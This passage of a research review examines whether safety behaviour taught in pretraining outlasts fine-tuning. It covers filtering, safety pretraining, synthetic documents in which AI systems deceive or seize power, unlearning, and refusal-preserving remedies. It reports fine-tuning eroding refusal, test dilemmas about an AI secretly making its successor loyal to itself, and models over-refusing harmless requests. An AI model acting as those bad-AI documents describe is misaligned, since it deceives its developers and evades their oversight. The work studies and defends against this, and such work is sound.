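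Next they trained the filtered models on the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models' biology scores stayed comparatively low throughout, whereas further training had usually defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' scores at all, but training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Evidently, circuit breaking had left knowledge in the weights that training could recover, and the filtered models had no such knowledge.

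Restoring missing facts takes a lot of training because each one must be taught separately. Zheng and colleagues' model recovered birthdays without being retaught them, but only because it had learned them before. Suppose a model lacks 10,000 unrelated facts and assigns equal probability to four possible answers for each. Identifying each right answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so training has to supply 20,000 bits. A model that can already both answer and refuse might need only 1 bit to stop refusing, because it just has to switch from one rule to another. Real biology is less random than this example, since some facts help predict others, but the difference in scale remains.

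Anyone who wants to restore the facts also needs documents that contain them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. Their biology documents came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models still did well on a test that supplied a passage containing each answer. Filtering had removed their stored knowledge of the facts but left intact their ability to read a scientific text.

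This result is weaker support for teaching dispositions in pretraining than it may seem, because it shows only that a gap in the model's knowledge lasted. Later training cannot overwrite a fact the model never learned, but it can damage a learned tendency to refuse, even if the model learned it during pretraining.

### Filtering out harmful text

Perhaps developers could create a similar gap in behavior by removing examples of harmful conduct from the pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different selections. All the models then went through the same kind of post-training, including safety examples, followed by fine-tuning on school math problems. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded at the end:

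| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

On its own, filtering out harmful documents made the model less safe. Rewriting the documents to keep the information and explain its danger worked better than deleting them. Maini and colleagues infer that a model has to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

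Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25 percent of the mix. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic output. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

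Their explanation is that a model represents rare concepts poorly. If vᵢ is the direction of internal activity that stands for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

A score of 0 means that a concept's direction is at right angles to every other, so researchers can push along it without disturbing anything else. A score near 1 means that it nearly coincides with another concept's direction. In a toy model that had to fit 12 concepts into 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. Classifiers that read the language models' internal activity recognized toxic text about 1 percentage point more accurately after the models trained on 4chan data. These results concern how easily developers can reduce toxicity, but they don't measure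 how long the reduction lasts.

Filtering worked well for biology but badly for harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. They suspect that it fails for propensities, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, because a model can show them without precise knowledge. They repeated this warning in the version they published in 2026 and still described it as speculation.

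They also tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. Both had learned to act as assistants. After training on several thousand harmful examples, versions of the filtered model were on average only slightly more resistant than versions of the ordinary one. The filtered versions were also much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance.

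The test results fit the warning, but they are not a controlled comparison of knowledge and dispositions. The biology models were four times as large, and the later training was of a different kind, because harmful examples demonstrate the unwanted behavior directly. A cleaner experiment would remove a set of facts and a type of behavior from the same model's pretraining data, then measure how much training it takes to restore each. Even so, the result is what we would expect from the argument about bits, because a model can learn to comply from a few demonstrations even after examples of compliance are deleted from its pretraining data.

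### What safety pretraining leaves behind

Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Maini and colleagues' full recipe included the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, and also marked harmful passages with a warning tag. When such a model writes an answer, a program can consider several continuations at once and drop those most likely to lead to the tag. Maini and colleagues call this SafeBeam. They report these shares of successful harmful requests:

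| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After math fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues describe the final increase in the safety-pretrained models as marginal, but that description doesn't seem to fit the model without SafeBeam, whose rate rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. Math fine-tuning undid most of the post-training safety gain in every row.

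The lead from safety pretraining lasted. Without SafeBeam, the safety-pretrained model was about 15 points safer than the ordinary one after pretraining and about 16 points safer at the end. This is probably the study's best evidence that a disposition taught in pretraining outlasts one taught afterward. However, the researchers tested the base models by asking them to continue harmful text and the later models with requests to an assistant, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable.

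The two kinds of safety training also differed in amount and content, not only in timing. The rewritten documents alone came to over 100 billion tokens, far more than the safety data in post-training, and they explained why things were harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on explanations were safer than models trained on stock refusals, even when both were introduced late in training.

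Maini and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of when a model learns the warning tags. After math fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 8 percent of the time if the model had learned the tags in pretraining, and about 30 percent if it had learned them only in post-training. But the second model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten documents and moral lessons, so the timing of the tags may not explain the difference.

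### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that pretraining can instill a lasting disposition. They hypothesized that a model told to act as an AI assistant draws on the text about AI in its training data, including many accounts of machines that deceive people or seize power. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first, the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with new midtraining, was pretrained on ordinary data. The second was pretrained on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were pretrained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

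The documents were based on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and interviews about AI risk. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For each question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the good choice and about as many in which it made the bad one. The nearly 15 million documents included news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to check whether the trained models had learned anything general.

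The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. All four went through the same post-training, and the later figures are for a prompt that told the model it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, before → after post-training | Textbook questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% → 41.0% | 39.6% → 38.8% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% → 31.4% | 21.7% → 25.7% |
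| Documents about bad AI added | 50.8% → 26.8% | 40.1% → 19.1% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9.2% → 12.4% | 5.9% → 9.6% |

The documents about good AI had a large effect that extended to the textbook questions and mostly survived post-training. Adding them also worked much better than removing text about AI, which fits the findings on toxic text. So O'Brien and colleagues' warning applies to filtering and does not mean that pretraining has no lasting effect on dispositions.

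The documents about bad AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training that model chose the bad option much less often than the model trained on ordinary data. If dispositions from pretraining simply persisted, it should have remained the worst of the four. Tice and colleagues mention Li and colleagues' explanation that exposure to bad behavior may make such behavior easier to correct in post-training.

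Other dispositions were less durable. The pretraining data also affected the models' scores for traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that effect. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. What the good documents taught was therefore opposed less directly than refusal usually is.

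### A result that changed

Tice and colleagues also tested whether harmless fine-tuning would return the models to their earlier behavior, as the elasticity hypothesis predicts. In the first version of the work, from December 2025, they reported that it mostly did for the model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on documents about bad AI. After about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming questions, both went most of the way back to the rates they had before post-training. They presented this as evidence of elasticity with realistic data.

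Tice and colleagues reversed this finding in the February 2026 version, where they state that they see no evidence of elasticity in this setting. They used the same kind of fine-tuning with about six times as many tokens (729 million), and every model stayed close to its level at the end of post-training.

Much else had changed between the versions. The number of synthetic documents rose from about 560,000 to nearly 15 million, and the models now read them throughout pretraining as well as in midtraining. The documents about good AI had originally been added to data with no other discussion of AI, but were now added to ordinary data. Another finding also reversed. In December, the model trained on documents about bad AI was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. With no system prompt, it chose the bad option 60 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary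 model. With so many changes, it is impossible to tell which one removed the rebound, and anyone who cites the earlier result as support for elasticity is relying on a finding that the researchers no longer report.

Tice and colleagues conclude from the new result that alignment pretraining robustly changes a model's final tendencies. The same result suggests that post-training can too. The model pretrained with documents about bad AI improved by 24 points during post-training and kept that improvement through the fine-tuning. If dispositions from pretraining lasted longer, this model should have lost some of that improvement while the model pretrained with documents about good AI kept its lead.

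That is very different from the collapse of refusal in Maini and colleagues' models. Differences between the tests may explain some of the contrast. Choosing between two written options is not much like declining a request, and some of the fine-tuning data was multiple-choice questions that had already appeared in midtraining. The models in *Safety Pretraining* were also much smaller.

### Content or timing?

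The model with good documents did better than the ordinary model, but the two were trained on different text, so the result does not show that pretraining was the best time to use those documents. They might have worked just as well later. To find out, researchers could take the ordinary model after pretraining, train it on the same documents in the same quantity, and then apply the same post-training and harmless fine-tuning. If it did as well as the model that was trained on them earlier, the content of the documents would explain the effect.

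Tice and colleagues ran part of this control by adding the good documents at different stages. These are the results on the article questions:

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |

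The model trained on the documents latest began post-training with by far the lowest rate, and finished within 2 points of the model trained on 11 times as many. This counts against the idea that a disposition must be taught early in pretraining to survive. The last two rows come closest to isolating timing, since both models were trained on the same documents in the same quantity, and the later training worked better. But the documents were also more concentrated in the later training, making up half of that short stage compared with about 1 percent of the midtraining before it.

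Early exposure may still have reduced the losses. The model trained on the documents throughout got worse by only 3 points in post-training, compared with 14 for each of the others. This resembles Feng and colleagues' result with music text, except that here the model with early exposure was also given far more documents. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on little other text about AI, the wording of the prompt determined whether the model given the documents early or the one given them latest did better after post-training.

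Changing the content while keeping the timing fixed had a clearer effect. In one version of midtraining, the researchers used about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. The stories had a much smaller effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. They contained a lot of plot and scenery and resembled the test questions less, so some of the main result may come from how closely the dilemma documents matched the test.

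In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied timing more systematically. They used the recipe from *Safety Pretraining* with models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They used only the safest text until they switched to a mix that included rewritten harmful text and refusals. Depending on the model, the switch came at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent, after 60 percent, or never.

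With ordinary sampling, the base models and assistants were safest when the switch came after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. After fine-tuning on math, switching at about 20 percent gave the best results. With SafeBeam, switching at the start was best. The base models that never switched were the least safe, which is consistent with the earlier work on filtering.

A late switch also meant less safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that timing must matter in its own right, because models with more safety data were not consistently safer. That is good evidence that more is not always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when it appears in pretraining. To separate timing from amount, an experiment would have to compress the same safety data into different parts of pretraining.

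On TriviaQA, a test of general facts, the same models scored 12.7 percent with an immediate switch, 10.0 percent with a switch at 20 percent, 5.8 percent at 60 percent and 6.0 percent with no switch. Models trained on more of the rewritten text generally scored higher on this test of knowledge, but the disposition they were taught, safety under ordinary sampling, was strongest when the switch came at an intermediate point. This is only one test of small models, and most of the other ability scores changed little.

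*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a later technique in which researchers train a base model on documents that state certain beliefs, store the changes in a small set of added weights, and attach those weights to a finished assistant. Training the assistant directly on the documents made its preferences less coherent and distorted its picture of reality. Attaching the weights instead avoided much of this damage and gave results similar to midtraining on the documents followed by post-training.

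So the beliefs did not have to be in place while the model learned to be an assistant. This is evidence that the content of the documents matters more than when the model is trained on them, though it also suggests that a base model learns such documents more cleanly than an assistant does. The post-training in that comparison used only 200,000 instruction examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. The paper also warns that a transplant may fail when later training has to act on the behavior, for example when the model must display a bad habit before developers can train it away.

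Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or train their models to reason, and longer post-training may matter a great deal. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such effects last. In one study, documents based on a written set of principles had effects that persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. A third found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist pressure.

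None of these experiments uses the same documents, in the same quantity and concentration, at different training stages and then tests what lasts. Some papers nevertheless treat the question as settled. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues for the claim that behaviors learned in pretraining are far more robust than those learned in fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues' experiments do not establish this, and Tice and colleagues found no return to pretraining behavior in their fine-tuning test.

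### When facts change behavior

It is also hard to say whether documents about AI teach a model stored knowledge or a disposition. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI hands control back to its operators learns that AI systems behave this way, which looks like knowledge. But its own choices also change when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* uses this approach deliberately, training a model on documents that state beliefs about values in order to give it those values.

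One way to keep the distinction is to divide the effect into a belief about AI assistants and a tendency to act like the character named in the prompt. Tice and colleagues have some evidence for the tendency. They wrote stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name and trained a model on them. When the prompt identified the model as that entity, it chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did.

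On this account, the belief and the tendency could last for different lengths of time, because post-training might change what kind of AI a model acts as without changing its beliefs about AI in general. This is a guess, but it could explain why the model trained on documents about bad AI improved so much. Researchers could test it by asking the model, before and after post-training, both what other AI systems would do and what it would do itself. The existing questions cannot separate the belief from the tendency, since a model could answer them correctly just by predicting which option an AI in the documents would pick.

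Tice and colleagues' good documents also had more in common with each other than ordinary facts do. They described thousands of situations, but the AI made the responsible choice in all of them. The false biology that O'Brien and colleagues added to midtraining may have lacked this consistency. They hoped it would make their filtered models even harder to teach, but it did not help overall and often raised the models' scores on the real biology. They suspect that the documents failed to form a coherent set of false beliefs because a language model had corrupted each one separately.

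In terms of durability, the lesson is therefore more like a rule than a list of facts, and a model can learn a rule or its opposite with little training. The ordinary base model made bad choices 44.7 percent of the time. A final 500 million tokens of documents about good AI lowered that rate to 0.9 percent, while the same amount about bad AI raised it to 73.5 percent.

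## Does a change in behavior show that knowledge has been removed?

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of drawing conclusions about a model's knowledge from its behavior. A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. This matters most for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities, such as private data or information useful for making weapons. Researchers have usually judged unlearning by whether the model still gives the answers.

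### Three ways to lose an answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving the boiling point of ammonia. The developer could delete the fact, so that nothing in the weights favors −33 °C over other temperatures. Or they could make the model unlikely to say "−33" in reply to this question, or train it to reply "I don't know". All three approaches might produce a model that fails the same test, but only the first removes the knowledge.

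The simplest way to lower the probability of an answer is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backward, adjusting the weights to raise the model's error on chosen text. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the right answer loses goes to other replies, and the method doesn't control which ones. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result is often gibberish or an invented answer. The paper also objects that such methods treat suppressing particular words as removing the knowledge behind them. For example, a model that no longer outputs "−33 °C" might still output "240 kelvin".

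Too much suppression can even reveal the answer. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that a test of one model's internal layers scored about 20 percent after unlearning, where guessing would score 50 percent. Reversing every answer would therefore score about 80 percent, so the model must still have information about which answers are right.

### A thin layer over an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation of how fine-tuning can hide an ability in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small models to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, among other tasks, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned models seemed to have lost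 the ability to count *a*, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored it.

Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". It was thinnest when they used a small learning rate, as developers commonly do. A larger learning rate sometimes changed the model's underlying computation too.

They also trained models that write children's stories to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they taught twists to a model that had seen none in pretraining. This is the control that was missing from the experiment with ten refusals. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one suppression method, which left the models at the same starting point as the control:

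| Steps of training on twists | Suppressed, larger learning rate | Suppressed, smaller learning rate | Never saw twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster than the control, so some of the skill had survived. Almost every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged few stories at each step. Even so, all six suppressed versions were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

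Jain and colleagues inferred that developers might accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on something unrelated. Later work has shown that this can happen, but Jain and colleagues revived abilities in their own experiments by training on data that required them. Those experiments showed that a model can retain a skill after it stops displaying it.

### Same outputs, different weights

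Perhaps those methods were too crude, and a model trained to behave exactly as if it had never had an ability would lose it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. (They are not the group that restored refusal by removing the largest weight changes.) They pretrained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model served as an "oracle", an example of perfect unlearning.

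They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, a process known as distillation. The training minimized

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

where P(v) is the probability the oracle gives to token v coming next, and Q(v) is the probability the student gives it. The sum is zero only if the two agree on every token. A second student started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. Both students came close to zero.

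The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The researchers tried ten learning rates and compared the fastest recoveries, so the gap did not come from a single poorly chosen rate. They got the same pattern with arithmetic, using an oracle that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

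The two students behaved almost identically, yet only the bilingual one retained something useful for Korean. Even a perfect score on a test of behavior therefore can't show that an ability has gone. The students probably differed because the bilingual model could match the oracle by masking its Korean, and nothing in the training required it to remove the underlying knowledge. The fresh student never had any Korean to mask, and the oracle's outputs did not teach it any.

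Developers do not usually have an oracle, because making one means retraining without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed an ability with existing unlearning methods, then trained a fresh model to copy the suppressed one. The copies relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

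Training a fresh model took as many steps as the original pretraining. To reduce the cost, the researchers tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the model until it recovers at least 95 percent of the suppressed model's performance on what it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. A higher α makes relearning slower but means the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. That compute is in addition to what the developer used to pretrain the original model. The method needed labels for only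 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

The method did less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers had the resources to repair it with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of its original pretraining data. With α at 0.25, relearning of hazardous knowledge slowed, but accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α at 0.6, accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability as this one did with α at 0.25.

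### One word for several goals

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for too many different things. They would reserve the word for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, F, from a model trained on a dataset D. Success means that

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance can compare either weights or behavior. They give other names to lowering the probability of an answer, scrambling internal activity, replacing one fact with another, and training a model to refuse.

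Their definition does not require the model to lose every fact in F. If F is one chemistry textbook, a model retrained without it would still learn the boiling point of ammonia from other sources. A model that refused to discuss anything in the textbook would appear to have forgotten more, but it would be less like the retrained model. Deleting a fact altogether is a further goal, and checking for it requires comparing the model with one that never learned the fact from any source.

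Yoon and colleagues find the same confusion in the standard tests. TOFU, a test based on fictional authors, was designed to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies dropped the comparison and only checked whether the model failed to answer. WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, has no retrained model for comparison. It measures whether performance has fallen, which suppression alone can cause.

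A model's failure to answer is arguably enough for a company that cares only about what users see, and Yoon and colleagues accept this for some purposes. It isn't enough when someone can train the model further, or when the unwanted data taught the model a general ability that affects its other answers.

Researchers who classify these methods disagree about DPO. Yang and colleagues list it under "knowledge deletion". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, put it among methods that train a model to reject questions, and Yoon and colleagues also describe it as a way to teach refusal. "Deletion" is the wrong word when DPO trains a model to favor refusals, though DPO can serve other purposes when it favors other replies.

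Fan and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions from WMDP. The results for two of them depended heavily on the test. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of unwanted answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on an unwanted subject toward a random direction. On multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, the NPO model scored 28 percent and the RMU model 27 percent, so the methods seemed equally successful. When the models had to write their own answers, 2 percent of the NPO model's responses and 16 percent of the RMU model's contained the right answer, compared with 70 percent before unlearning.

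But the lower figure for NPO does not show that it removed more knowledge, because a model that can no longer write a sentence will fail a test of what it knows even if the knowledge is still there. In one example, the NPO model just repeated a meaningless fragment. It also scored only 46 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 60 percent for the RMU model.

Fan and colleagues also retrained the models for 100 steps on the material they were supposed to have unlearned. This generally undid less of the unlearning from methods that lower probabilities, such as NPO, than from RMU and similar methods, though fine-tuning on unrelated material could reverse that order. But without a model that never had the knowledge to compare against, we can't tell from the scores how much of the recovery was new learning.

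### Removal that survived retraining

A better test is to retrain a model on some of the removed facts and check whether others return, as with the invented birthdays. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods failed this test, with recovery rates above 88 percent.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report much better results with a method called JensUn. They used it to remove 100 obscure historical facts from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They counted a fact as removed only if the model failed every one of many rewordings of the question, including versions that came after worked examples on other subjects. By this strict standard, the model originally knew 76 percent of the facts. The table shows how many it could still give after 400 steps of unlearning, and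 after further training on either unrelated data or related facts that it was supposed to keep:

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on other facts | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn also did well when the researchers retrained the model on some of the removed facts. After 200 steps of retraining on two of the five historical topics, the model could answer 5 percent of questions about the other three, and after 1,000 steps it could answer 15 percent. In another test, they removed 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and retrained the model on up to ten of them, and it recovered at most one of the others. Storing the weights at lower precision also revealed little or nothing, although it has exposed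 hidden knowledge in models treated with other unlearning methods.

The result depended on the number of unlearning steps. After only 200 steps of JensUn, training on related facts brought recall back up to 23 percent.

JensUn trains the model to answer unwanted questions with "No idea", which makes the result awkward to classify. The method resembles training toward a fixed reply with KL divergence, the measure Lee and colleagues used for distillation, but it starts more gently. If q is the probability the model gives to the next token of the target reply, the initial push on the model's output scores has size

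2(1 − q) for KL divergence
q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn

When q is 0.001, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The part of the training that preserves other knowledge can keep up with the unlearning, so the model suffers less damage. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 50 runs. What a model unlearned before its error on other text had risen by 0.1 percent tended to stay unlearned, but fine-tuning usually reversed what it unlearned after that.

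JensUn may have deleted the facts, or it may have taught an unusually durable refusal. The tests on held-out facts favor deletion, since learning to answer half the questions about Salem should weaken a habit of saying "No idea" to the others. However, the scores do not distinguish wrong dates, which would suggest that the facts were gone, from further replies of "No idea", which would leave open whether they were still there. Singh and colleagues also had no comparison model that had never learned the facts.

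*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its unlearned models with a model trained without the removed data. After retraining on a tenth of that data, models unlearned with the paper's version of NPO stayed close to that model in how easily the removed text could be extracted.

The clearest case of deletion had to be planned before pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only those weights, which were switched off while the model trained on articles labeled as other subjects. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to match a normally trained model, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models pretrained without the biology articles needed 85 to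 92 million, so the deletion was about as thorough as leaving the articles out of pretraining.

### When suppression fails

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)*, a survey, reports the conclusion that existing unlearning methods are about as fragile as safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. A model that has learned to withhold a fact has acquired a disposition. If further training makes it state the fact again, it has lost that disposition but still has the knowledge. The survey's conclusion therefore compares two dispositions, both taught after pretraining, and is not evidence that knowledge and dispositions are equally fragile.

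Such a failure is not evidence of how hard it would be to restore the fact to a model that truly lacked it. That evidence has to come from models like Shilov and colleagues' or the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. If anything, the failure suggests that knowledge can be durable, since the fact survived both the training that hid it and the training that brought it back.

Suppression can also be hard to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's error on such text. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered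 model after pretraining raised the requirement only to 0.15 million.

The suppressed model therefore learned about 20 times as slowly as one that had missed most of the medical text. Missing knowledge alone can't explain that gap, so the suppression must have made the subject harder to learn. This means slow relearning doesn't prove deletion any more than a wrong answer does, unless researchers can also rule out such an obstacle.

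## Do methods that protect knowledge also protect refusal?

If one process causes the loss of both facts and refusal, remedies for forgotten facts and skills should also preserve refusal. Many do, but this is only weak evidence for a single process. Cases where a remedy preserves facts and skills but not refusal, or the reverse, are more informative.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested six standard remedies on refusal. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless math problems or code. These are the results for five of the remedies:

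| Remedy | Harmful requests that succeeded after math | Math score | Harmful requests that succeeded after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay with output matching | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient correction | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Matching internal activity | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
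| Weight penalty | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Every remedy helped, though some made the model worse at learning to code. The study did not measure how the remedies affected the model's older knowledge, so evidence about that has to come from other sources.

### Replay

Replay mixes some earlier training data into the new data, so that training keeps correcting errors on both. Zheng and colleagues tested it with their data about invented people. Without replay, their model answered only 11 percent of the old questions correctly after it had learned about new people. With a fifth of the old data replayed, it answered 77 percent correctly, so most of its correct answers were to questions it had not practiced during replay. Replaying half the old data raised this only to 81 percent.

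Refusal needs even less replay. Alssum and colleagues usually stored 250 safety examples for a run with 5,000 math problems. In a harder test, a tenth of the new data was harmful, and 77 percent of harmful requests succeeded without a remedy. Storing just 50 safety examples reduced that to 3.5 percent. Gradient correction also relies on stored examples. If g is the gradient for the new task and s is the gradient for the stored refusals, the method checks whether a step that helps the new task would make the refusals less likely. If so, it replaces g with

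g − (g·s / |s|²) s

which removes the conflicting part.

Replay can also do more than preserve what was there. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two forms of it with the formula

total error = new-task error + β · error on stored replies + α · distance from the original outputs

With β = 1 and α = 0, the model trains on the stored replies, which included refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With β = 0 and α = 1, it learns to give each possible token the same score as the original model did. The researchers trained models on code, German news summaries and science questions in turn, with 500 stored examples alongside the 5,000 for each task. The table shows averages over three task orders.

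| Training | Mistral: harmful requests that succeeded | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests that succeeded | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No remedy | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Practicing stored replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

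Matching outputs kept both models close to their original behavior, so Mistral still tended to answer harmful requests and Llama still tended to refuse harmless ones. Training on stored replies made Mistral refuse far more than it ever had before, which makes it new safety training rather than protection against forgetting.

The models' internal activity supports this reading for Llama. Removing the direction most associated with refusal eliminated 69 percent of refusals in the original model and 71 percent after output matching, but only 6 percent after practice with stored replies. The model that practiced with stored replies apparently refused through some other mechanism, although the researchers removed only one direction, taken from a single layer.

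Skills hardly needed protecting in this experiment. Without a remedy, scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of at most 2.3 points from their peak, while Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by more than 30 points.

### Weight penalties, merging and frozen layers

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier learning. It minimizes

new-task error + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

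where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old behavior is to that weight. The penalty works like a spring attached to each weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones, and λ sets the overall stiffness.

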